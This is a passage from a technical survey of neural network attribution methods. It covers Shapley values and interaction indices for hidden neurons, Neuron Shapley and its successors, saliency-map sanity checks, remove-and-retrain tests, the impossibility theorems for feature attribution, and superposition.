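The remaining neurons recompute their activations after an ablation, so ablating an early neuron also changes the later ones that depend on it. The game can therefore include neurons from different layers without counting an effect twice. If one neuron affects the output only through another in a later layer, total effects give both full credit, but Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output changes only when both neurons are in the coalition. The drawback is that in a chain of ten such neurons, each gets a tenth of the credit, although ablating any one of them would remove the whole effect.

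If we ablate neurons in the example network by setting them to their reference activations, the payoff is 0 when both h1 and h2 are ablated, 1 when only one is, and 2 when neither is. Each neuron's Shapley value is therefore 1, the same as its conductance. Shapley values add no information beyond conductance here because the output is the sum of the two neurons.

### Backup and cooperation

Shapley values can give credit to neurons that single ablations and gradients score at zero. If the output is min(1, a + b) and neurons a and b are both at 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero. Setting both to 0 takes the output to 0. In the Shapley game, the first neuron to join raises the payoff from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

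Deep SHAP would also give 1/2 each here, but its players are the inputs, and hidden neurons only carry the scores backward. If b were 3 instead of 1, Deep SHAP would multiply both activations by the same average slope, 1/4, and pass back 1/4 through a and 3/4 through b. In the neuron game, the scores would stay at 1/2, because either neuron alone would still bring the output to 1.

The average also hides whether the network needs a particular neuron. If the output were max(0, a + b − 1), both neurons would be necessary. Whichever joined second would get the credit, so the scores would again be 1/2 each. A score of 1/2 can therefore belong to a neuron that the network can do without, as long as its partner works, or to one whose removal alone reduces the output to zero.

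The interaction index separates the two cases, with −1 for the backup pair and 1 for the cooperating pair. For more than two players, *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the general formula, which Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999:

I(a, b) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that contains neither a nor b. With three neurons, S is either empty or contains only the third neuron, and both cases have a weight of 1/2. The table shows three functions that the Shapley value cannot tell apart:

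| The output is 1 if the coalition has | Effect of ablating one neuron | Shapley value of each | Interaction of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of the three | 0 | 1/3 | −1/2 |
| at least two of the three | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The zero in the middle row is an average of two opposite interactions between a and b. Without the third neuron, both are needed, which contributes 1, and with it, either is enough, which contributes −1. A pair index can therefore be zero even when the two neurons interact, because its terms can cancel as they do in the Shapley value. Calculating the index for every pair also takes a lot of compute, since one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B contains about 103 million pairs of neurons.

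### Interactions in trained networks

Researchers have therefore measured interactions among small sets of units. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports synergy minus redundancy for all 45 pairs among ten attention heads of GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing sentences like "John gave a book to" with the right name. Pairs of heads with the same role were mostly redundant. The strongest synergy, 0.193, was between a head that detects repeated text and a later head that helps suppress the repeated name. This matches the roles that other work had established for these heads.

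The sign is easy to get backwards because ablation starts from the full network. If two neurons are redundant, ablating both does more damage than the separate ablations combined (1 versus 0 + 0 in the example above). If both are necessary, it does less (1 versus 1 + 1).

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) seems to have made this mistake. The study ablated learned features three at a time in a model of single-cell data. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the three separate effects and only 0.14% were larger. The paper interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But such a gate would produce the same pattern, because it fails as soon as one feature is missing. So would three features in series on the same path. The results are, however, evidence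 against backup in the sense of min(1, a + b).

In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) looked for cooperating groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and two other language models that they had tuned to rank search results. One of their pair scores is the negative of the interaction from ablation. It gives 1 for the backup pair and −1 for the cooperating pair, yet they call positive values synergy. Ablating their groups hurt performance on unfamiliar data three to five times as much as ablating groups from ordinary clustering, as one would expect if a group contained its own backups.

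The score has another problem. Chowdhury and colleagues compute the output directly from the neurons' layer with a fixed linear formula. No two neurons interact in a weighted sum, so under the published definitions every pair should score zero. It is unclear where their nonzero scores come from, and the groups may matter for some other reason.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, were the first to compute Shapley values for the hidden units of a large network. Their main test case was Inception-v3, a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The players were its 17,216 convolutional filters, the payoff was accuracy on a random batch of 128 images, and they ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average over validation images. Their algorithm estimates the scores as follows:

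1. Put the filters in a random order, ablate them one after another, and record the drop in accuracy at each step.
2. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, treat the network as dead, and record a contribution of zero for every remaining filter.
3. Repeat with new orders, and keep a running average and a confidence interval for each filter.
4. Stop sampling any filter whose interval lies clearly above or below the 100th-highest average. Finish when no filter is in doubt.

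The last step treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines with as few pulls as possible. It estimates values less precisely for filters that are obviously important or obviously not. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network that Ghorbani and Zou trained to classify faces as male or female, it needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling took, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from plain sampling. Stopping early saved roughly another factor of ten.

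Ablating the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Ablating 20 cut it to 8%, and ablating 30 reduced it to chance. Ablating 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by conductance, the gradient-based score, it took twice as many to reduce accuracy to chance.

The result shows that the network cannot work without these 30 filters, but not that they perform most of its computation. Many of the top 100 are in the early layers, where a filter processes every location of every image and everything later depends on its output. A filter is also a much larger unit than a transformer neuron, because ablating it removes a whole map of activations. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether ablating 30 single neurons could disable a language model.

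Filters with backups also get less credit than the definition suggests. Ablating about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3, and most orders ended before 1,500 filters were removed. Nearly all the credit therefore comes from coalitions with more than 90% of the filters in place. An essential filter with no backup falls among the first 1,500 in about one order in 11. A filter with a perfect backup gets credit only if its backup has already been removed and the network still works, which happens in about one order in 260. The two kinds of filter can be equally important in an abstract example, but this ranking would put them far apart.

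Scores can be negative, and Ghorbani and Zou used this to repair networks. They computed scores with accuracy on a balanced set of faces as the payoff, then ablated the SqueezeNet filters with the most negative scores. Accuracy on black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original data. In another test they ablated the 16 Inception-v3 filters that contributed most to attacks with imperceptibly altered images. The attacks' success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could design new attacks against the repaired network.

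### Later studies of hidden units

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, apply the same game to several kinds of network, under the name multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis. They started with a small network that reads handwritten digits, ablating its 200 hidden neurons by setting them to zero. They trained some copies with a penalty on large weights and some without. The penalty made the networks rely more heavily on a few neurons. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced the penalised networks to chance, while the others kept an accuracy of 50%. Removing the 160 lowest-scoring neurons did not harm the penalised networks and slightly harmed the others.

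The largest case was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which every layer has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks two of them for each token. The 256 experts were the players, and the payoffs were scores on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Removing one expert in the first layer cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer made no significant difference.

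Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to choose which experts to remove while the model solved school maths problems, of which it normally got about 65% right. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy about as much as removing the single highest-scoring one, and with the top 40 removed the model solved none of the problems. The ranking was less reliable at the bottom, where removing the lowest expert improved accuracy slightly but removing the lowest five lowered it by 4%. Dixit and colleagues say that individual scores cannot show whether two units overlap, and they leave the study of pairs to later work.

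A payoff can also have many parts. In a network that generates faces, Dixit and colleagues scored each filter separately for every pixel, so each filter's scores form an image. Removing a group of filters that contributed to brown hair turned the faces blond.

In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) use the scores during training. A network that learns one task after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones, because new training overwrites the old weights. After each task, they estimate the Shapley values of the filters in ResNet-18, an image classifier, using mean ablation and the three shortcuts from Neuron Shapley. They then freeze the top-scoring filters, so later tasks can use them but not change them.

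On ImageNet split into ten tasks, the method reached 57.8% accuracy when the network was told which task each image belonged to, compared with 51.4% for the next-best method that stores no old images. Without the task labels, accuracy was 41.3% compared with 38.4%, although another table in the paper gives 39.4% for the method in the same setting, which would reduce its lead to one point. Training took 47 hours, compared with 38 for the next-best method.

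On CIFAR-100, the Shapley method reached 79.8%, compared with 64.0% for WSN, which also protects a subset of the network for each task. But WSN selects individual weights and the Shapley method selects whole filters, so these results don't show how much of the gap comes from the Shapley scores. A fairer test would freeze the same number of filters using a score that takes less compute, such as activation times gradient.

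### The cost for a language model

Each random order of the players takes about one payoff evaluation per player. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders for Mixtral's 256 experts, which took just under nine days on one graphics card, or about three seconds per evaluation.

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so going through them in a single order takes about that many forward passes. At 0.069 seconds per pass, which Liu and colleagues measured on a workstation card, one order takes almost nine hours for one prompt, and 1,000 orders would take a year. If each neuron counted as a separate player at every position of a 100-token prompt, 1,000 orders would take a century.

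A thousand orders would still leave a noticeable error. In the example with two backup neurons, each order gives a neuron a credit of 0 or 1, so it takes 2,500 orders to reduce the standard error to 0.01. Exact computation is impractical even for small networks. Vahedifar and colleagues tried it on a simple dataset of handwritten digits and gave up after a week on four graphics cards, with 30% of the calculation done.

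The shortcuts help but do not fully solve the problem. If a language model broke down after losing 10% of its neurons, as Inception-v3 does, stopping early would cut the computation from a year to about five weeks. Another option is to choose 1,000 neurons by a gradient-based score and play the game only among those, leaving the others intact. Evaluating a thousand orders would then take about 19 hours. The Shapley values would show how the chosen neurons share their joint effect, but they would not cover any neuron that the gradient-based score had missed.

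In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues restrict coalitions to neurons in the same layer. A neuron in a layer of N still has 2^(N−1) possible coalitions, so instead of evaluating them they approximate the Shapley value with integrated gradients on the activations, which takes less computation. They use a baseline of zero and 50 steps. For the two backup neurons, this gives the correct 1/2 each when their activations are equal, but 1/4 and 3/4 when their activations are 1 and 3, as Deep SHAP does. Ghorbani and Zou also object to scoring one layer at a time, because it leaves out interactions between layers.

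### Networks with most neurons ablated

Even with unlimited computing power, some of the coalitions would be questionable. The Shapley formula gives each coalition size the same total weight, so half of the weight falls on coalitions that lack more than half of the neurons. Training never put the network in such a state, and nothing constrains what the network computes there.

Ablating a neuron can create signals that were absent from the original computation. If a ReLU neuron receives 1 from one neuron and −2 from another, it is off, but ablating the second neuron turns it on. Khakzar and colleagues demonstrated this effect in VGG-16, an image classifier, with a deliberately bad pruning procedure that kept the network's response nearly the same while removing neurons that had been active on the image. When 10% of the neurons were left, about 69% of those had been inactive in the intact network,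 so the pruned network produced its response largely through different neurons. *MinShap* (2026) lists this kind of reconfiguration, along with strong redundancy, among the conditions that can make its own method for scoring parts of a network fail.

How much harm the strange states do depends on the payoff. If the payoff is accuracy, a broken network scores near zero whichever neurons remain, so evaluating these coalitions wastes time but adds little to the neurons' scores. A logit has no such floor and can vary widely in a broken network, and those changes count as much in the average as the contributions in a working one.

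Mean ablation reduces the problem. Ghorbani and Zou chose it over setting neurons to zero because it preserves the average signal that the next layer receives. But the neurons' separate averages can form a combination that no real input produces. If one neuron fires for dogs that face left and another for dogs that face right, both averages might be 1/2, and no photograph produces that pair of values. In Inception-v3, ablating a tenth of the filters ruined the network's performance even with mean ablation.

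Resampled ablation copies the activations of all the ablated neurons from one other input, chosen at random, so the copied values are consistent with each other. If nearly every neuron is ablated, the network is close to its ordinary state on that other input, so the smallest coalitions become the most natural ones instead of the least. The problem is now with mid-sized coalitions, where half of the neurons respond to one photograph and half to another, and both dog neurons may fire at once. The payoff also depends on which input is drawn, so each coalition needs an average over several draws, which multiplies the number of forward passes again.

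Training can instead expose the network to missing filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, switching off a random half of its filters at each step. Its accuracy was 95%, compared with 98% for the original, and it withstood the loss of almost half of its filters when the lowest-scoring ones were removed first. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still destroyed its performance.

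## Tests of whether input heatmaps reflect the model

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network or training data, so it cannot explain why a classifier chose a label. Yet *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used photographs to show that an edge detector's output can look very similar to a saliency map. A heatmap that neatly outlines a bird is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on the bird. The paper instead proposed testing a map by destroying what the network has learned and checking whether the map changes.

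### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues take a trained network, replace the weights of its output layer with random numbers, and compute a new map for the same image. Then they randomise the next layer down and continue until all the weights are random, which takes 17 steps for Inception-v3. They also randomise one layer at a time, keeping the others trained. A method whose map never changes would give the same explanation for a good classifier and a useless one.

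They compared the old and new maps in several ways. One was the correlation between the two rankings of the pixels, computed once with signed scores and once with absolute values. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

As more of the network was randomized, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation of signed scores with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the bird was still visible in the maps after several more steps of randomization.

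The split arises because both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by the input's difference from the baseline. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image's structure still dominated the product. In pictures of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so they always score zero and the digit stands out.

In a second experiment, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks matched over 95% of those labels. These networks could only memorise the training images, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores changed but the maps still showed the digit. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the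 digit.

Edges can appear in a saliency map even when the network's weights are random. Suppose a network slides one random three-by-three filter over a picture, applies a ReLU at each location, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs and the edge shows up in the map.

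### The choice of task and similarity measure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test's result depends on the task as well as the method. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network will highlight it. An untrained network's map will also highlight the digit if the network responds to whatever is in the picture. The two maps can therefore match even when the method has no fault.

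They designed tasks in which the trained and untrained networks should attend to different things. In one, they added a random shape to some of the digit pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to say what had been added. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labeled the pair by whichever one belonged to a chosen set of five classes. With the plain gradient and with guided backpropagation, an untrained network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso.

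So guided backpropagation does depend on the network, but the experiments don't show that it depends on all of it. Networks trained on different tasks, or not trained at all, also differ in their early layers, so a method that ignored every late layer could still produce different maps for them. Yona and Greenfeld's objection also doesn't explain why, in the original test, the plain gradient changed on the same pictures where guided backpropagation did not.

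The result also depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps for Inception-v3 were about as stable as the guided backpropagation maps, yet Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, smooth blobs, which can easily have similar local patterns. A method that returned fresh random numbers for every network would pass with any of these measures because its maps would not resemble each other, so a pass shows very little. Yona and Greenfeld likewise conclude that the condition may be too weak to choose between methods.

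*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original experiment's code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. In the paper's own version of the experiment, randomising the last layer, which makes the final decision between classes, still did not change the maps.

### Why some backward rules ignore the later layers

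Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in most methods that replace the gradient with a special backward rule. Their explanation is clearest for the z⁺ rule, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. This rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and gives none to inputs that contribute negatively.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and so does every layer below it. The rule sends 70% of A's relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while B's relevance splits 40% to 60%. Suppose also that one class puts all its relevance on A and another puts it all on B, and that each lower layer divides relevance in the same way. The table gives the percentages that reach the two neurons:

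| Layers passed | Class that starts at A | Class that starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 |
| 1 | 70, 30 | 40, 60 |
| 2 | 61, 39 | 52, 48 |
| 3 | 58.3, 41.7 | 55.6, 44.4 |
| 10 | 57.1, 42.9 | 57.1, 42.9 |

After ten layers, the two classes have the same map because each layer averages the relevance it receives, and repeated averaging removes the difference between the starting points. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers can then change only the overall scale of the map, which disappears when the software normalises the colours.

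Negative shares prevent this convergence. Suppose A passes back 150% and −50%, and B passes back −20% and 120%. Each neuron still passes back 100% in total, but the gap between the two classes at the first neuron grows from 100 to 170 points in one layer. The basic relevance rule has negative shares, and in a ReLU network it gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it does not converge. The gamma rule lies between the basic rule and the z⁺ rule, which it approaches as γ grows.

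DeepLIFT was the only special rule to pass. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but negative weights turn one into the other at each layer, so the two keep mixing. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged as fast as any other method. Guided backpropagation fails in a related way because it sets negative signals to zero. That step is not a matrix multiplication, so the proof does not cover it.

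They measured the effect on 200 images with a small network and two large ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They sent two random relevance vectors backward from the same layer, rather than randomising weights, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every method except DeepLIFT and the basic relevance rule. They also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. The two maps were almost the same for the converging methods, with an SSIM close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

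A common fix is to use the basic rule in the last, densely connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers below. With this fix, the last layers of VGG-16 could brighten or dim regions of the map but not change the details within them, and the maps for ResNet-50 still converged. Most pictures in standard datasets contain one object, which may be why few people had noticed the problem. Sixt and colleagues add that the problem may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans where the signs of disease are local and nothing in the image contradicts them.

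*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading these maps as pictures of the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores. Such a map might help someone look for a spurious cue, but it would not be an attribution for one class, and readers should not compare its values as if it were.

### Removing the highest-scored pixels

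Randomisation can reveal that a map does not depend on the network, but it does not show whether the highest-scored pixels matter to the classifier. A more direct test blanks out those pixels and measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the serious objection that accuracy may fall simply because the classifier was not trained on such images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the first network failed because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained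 on, not because they lacked important pixels.

Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
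4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the average with the result of removing random pixels.

Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should make accuracy fall faster than removing random pixels. Testing 18 methods on three datasets took 1,350 training runs. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad, which averages scores over noisy copies of the image, made the results worse. Two variants, one that squares the scores before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random removal.

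Hooker and colleagues illustrated the problem that retraining fixes with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. When they removed features by this ranking without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones were left to remove.

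Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network may use different features from the old one. For the model f = x1 from the earlier example, with data in which x2 always equals x1, a method that gives x1 all the credit is correct. But after x1 is removed, a retrained model can use x2 and lose no accuracy, so the method would appear useless under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so almost every pixel has a redundant copy nearby.

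This redundancy probably gives an advantage to smooth maps. Removing a solid patch also removes each pixel's neighbours, whereas scattered missing pixels can be guessed from those that remain. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. For Deep SHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were missing. The paper's own method did much better than these three but slightly worse than Grad-CAM, and smoothing its maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. A high ROAR score may therefore result from a map's smoothness, and a low one from redundancy in the image, so neither shows how faithful the map is to the original network.

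### Deleting tokens from a language model's input

Retraining a large language model after each deletion is impractical, so researchers delete tokens without retraining and measure the change in the model's prediction. This brings back the problem of abnormal input. Zhao and Shan use a gentler version of the test that scales each token's score to lie between 0 and 1 and treats it as a probability. To test removal, they blank each token with that probability. To test sufficiency, or whether the important tokens are enough on their own, they keep each token with that probability. Both tests measure how much the next-token probabilities change, relative to the change when every token is blanked.

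Huang and Chan noticed that this test rewards methods for giving high scores in general. Suppose one method gives three tokens the scores 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16, and another gives them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Both methods rank the tokens the same way, but in the sufficiency test the first keeps 1.46 tokens on average and the second keeps 2. Because the second method keeps more of the text, the model's prediction will usually be closer to its prediction on the full text.

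The Grad-ELLM paper's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average score equals a target π. In the example, squaring the second method's scores gives the first method's, so the two get the same result. The paper repeats the test over the whole range of π, because a method may find a few tokens that suffice for the prediction and still miss much of what the model uses. With this control, no single method was best at sufficiency on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, did well at removal.

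Even with the correction, the altered text is not normal, because each random draw in Huang and Chan's formula still replaces whole tokens with zero vectors. Signed scores, such as those from integrated gradients, also have to be squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, so the test rates the squeezed scores rather than the original ones. Liu and colleagues deleted a fixed share of the top-ranked tokens, which avoids the unequal amounts of text but ignores the sizes of the scores.

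Blanking a token usually makes a transformer attend more to the others, which can hide the token's importance or cause changes elsewhere. Huang and Chan therefore run the test both with attention recomputed and with attention held at its original values. Holding attention fixed measures the effect of the content each token supplied, while recomputing it also includes the effect of the change in attention. A method that freezes the attention pattern when it computes scores should do better in the fixed version, because both leave out changes in attention. This may be one reason why different tests of attribution often lead to very different conclusions, as Deng and colleagues report.

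### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values and integrated gradients are, in general, no more reliable than a guess for predicting how a small change to an input would affect a model's output. For example, if a bank's model refuses someone a loan and income has a positive attribution score, a slightly higher income would not necessarily improve the result.

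The theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties. One is the summing property. The other is a form of linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The question concerns how the output changes when one feature moves within a certain distance of its present value, and the baseline is at least partly outside that range.
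- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Suppose a user relies on the score alone to decide whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. The user's accuracy can be measured on two models, the least favourable one whose output rises and the least favourable one whose output falls. A coin toss is right half the time on each. Always answering "rises" is right 100% of the time on the first and never on the second. In both cases the two rates add up to 1, and by the theorem no rule based on these scores can achieve a higher sum.

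Three models with a single feature are enough to show why. The feature's present value is 2, the baseline is 0, and the question concerns values between 1.5 and 2.5. Each model consists of straight lines through the outputs in the table:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
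| C | 11 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −10 |

With only one feature, the summing property fixes the score as the model's output when the feature is 2 (the input) minus its output when the feature is 0 (the baseline). Models A and B both score 1, although raising the feature from 2 raises A's output and lowers B's. Models A and C are identical near the input but score 1 and −10, because the score also depends on the output at the baseline, and a model can do anything between the baseline and the region near the input.

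The full proof uses the same construction for a model with many features. The model is a sum of one-feature functions, so linearity reduces the problem to a single feature. For any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, the proof adjusts the slopes outside the range until both models have the same score. A rule that uses only the score must then output "falls" with the same probability p for both models. It is right with probability 1 − p for the rising model and p for the falling one, and these add up to 1.

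The construction also applies to hidden neurons, because the layers above a hidden layer form a function of its neurons. Conductance has both properties, so we can't tell from a neuron's conductance what a small change to that neuron would do either.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's guarantee covers the worst case, but trained networks aren't chosen to be worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a calculation and an experiment. The calculation uses a baseline they specify and models of the form ax² − x, or with a higher power in place of x², where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, the score and the slope differ in sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. The theorem itself doesn't apply to these functions because they are too simple.

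Researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They recorded whether the output was higher, on average, when the feature rose or when it fell, and whether the output varied unusually much, then tried to predict both results from the attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

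Part of this failure may come from how the experiment predicted the direction, which was by comparing the raw score with a threshold. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, which can be negative. In the linear model f = x, with an input of −1 and a baseline of 0, the score is −1 even though raising x raises the output. A user who knows the baseline could divide by the difference and get the right sign. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. This would be expected if the sign of the difference mattered, because few inputs lie below the minimum. Dividing by the difference would not help with models A and B, which have the same baseline and the same score.

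The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a small enough range, the gradient always distinguishes a feature that matters from one that does not, though it fails for larger changes. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves a related result, that no method can have the summing property and also respond only to what the model does within a fixed distance of the input. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a local method should give 0, while the summing property with a baseline of 0 requires 1.

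A score that divides up the gap between an output and its baseline still does so correctly, but the theorem counts against using it to predict the effect of small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to choices that a paper leaves unstated, such as the baseline, the kind of perturbation and the backward rule, and argues that a claim cannot be interpreted without knowing them. One way around the theorem is to choose a baseline within the range of interest. If the applicant wants to know about an income 5% higher, that income can be the baseline, and the score is then the exact effect of the change. With only one feature changing, though, this is the same as running the model twice.

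Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing for an effect by running the model. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, one can change the watermark many times and see whether the output changes. They give a formula for how many runs this takes if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. In their example, the features change by up to 5%, and a change of more than 1% in the output counts as an effect. Five runs then give a 92% chance of detecting an effect for a single feature. For ten features that may have to change together, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

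Scores that a method optimises for a stated task can also fall outside the theorem. Fong and Vedaldi, for example, search for a blurring mask that changes the probability of a class. The search runs the altered model many times, and the resulting mask need not satisfy the summing property or linearity, so the proof does not apply. But Bilodeau and colleagues say that nobody has established mathematically when the existing methods of this kind are reliable. A mask that works well for blurring may also reveal little about what happens if the same pixels change colour.

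Other impossibility results rest on different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions with a group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers networks trained separately on the same data. If features x1 and x2 are always equal, one run may learn f = x1 and another g = x2, and no single ranking of the features is faithful to both. Averaging the scores over many trained models makes the ranking stable and splits the credit fairly between the two features, but the average no longer describes how any one model works.

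## Whether a single neuron is the right unit

A saliency map scores pixels or words, which a reader can recognise, but hidden neurons have no such labels. Even an exact score for a neuron means little to someone who doesn't know what the neuron responds to, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on things as different as poetry and dice. It also reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Some of the others may have a single meaning that is hard to put into a few words, so polysemanticity is probably less common than this figure suggests.

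### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if only a few of the concepts are present at a time. Suppose x1 and x2 measure two unrelated concepts and each is 0 on most inputs. The network stores both in one number, h = x1 − x2, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x1 is 0.7 and x2 is 0, both readings are exact. If x1 is 0.7 and x2 is 0.4, h is 0.3 and the readings are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. But if each concept is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, they occur together on only one input in 400.

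In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks learn this arrangement in training. The networks had to compress 20 numbers into five hidden coordinates and then recover them. When the numbers were never zero, a network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As zeros became more common, it stored more of the numbers, starting with the less important ones and at first in opposite pairs like x1 and x2. Networks without the final ReLU never did this.

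When Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU in the hidden layer, each neuron represented one concept if the concepts were common and several if they were rare. Many neurons had one strongly weighted concept and a few weaker ones, so their highest activations nearly always came from the main concept and their lower ones from a mixture. This matters for attribution because researchers often label a neuron by the examples that activate it most, and a label that looks clean may not explain why the neuron is active on an ordinary input. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models show a similar pattern but consider it very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

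### A correct score with an unclear meaning

A neuron's score can still be correct under superposition. If a neuron that fires on both poetry and dice raises the output by 2, its score is 2, and ablating it lowers the output by 2. But the reader can't tell from the score whether the network used the poetry or the dice.

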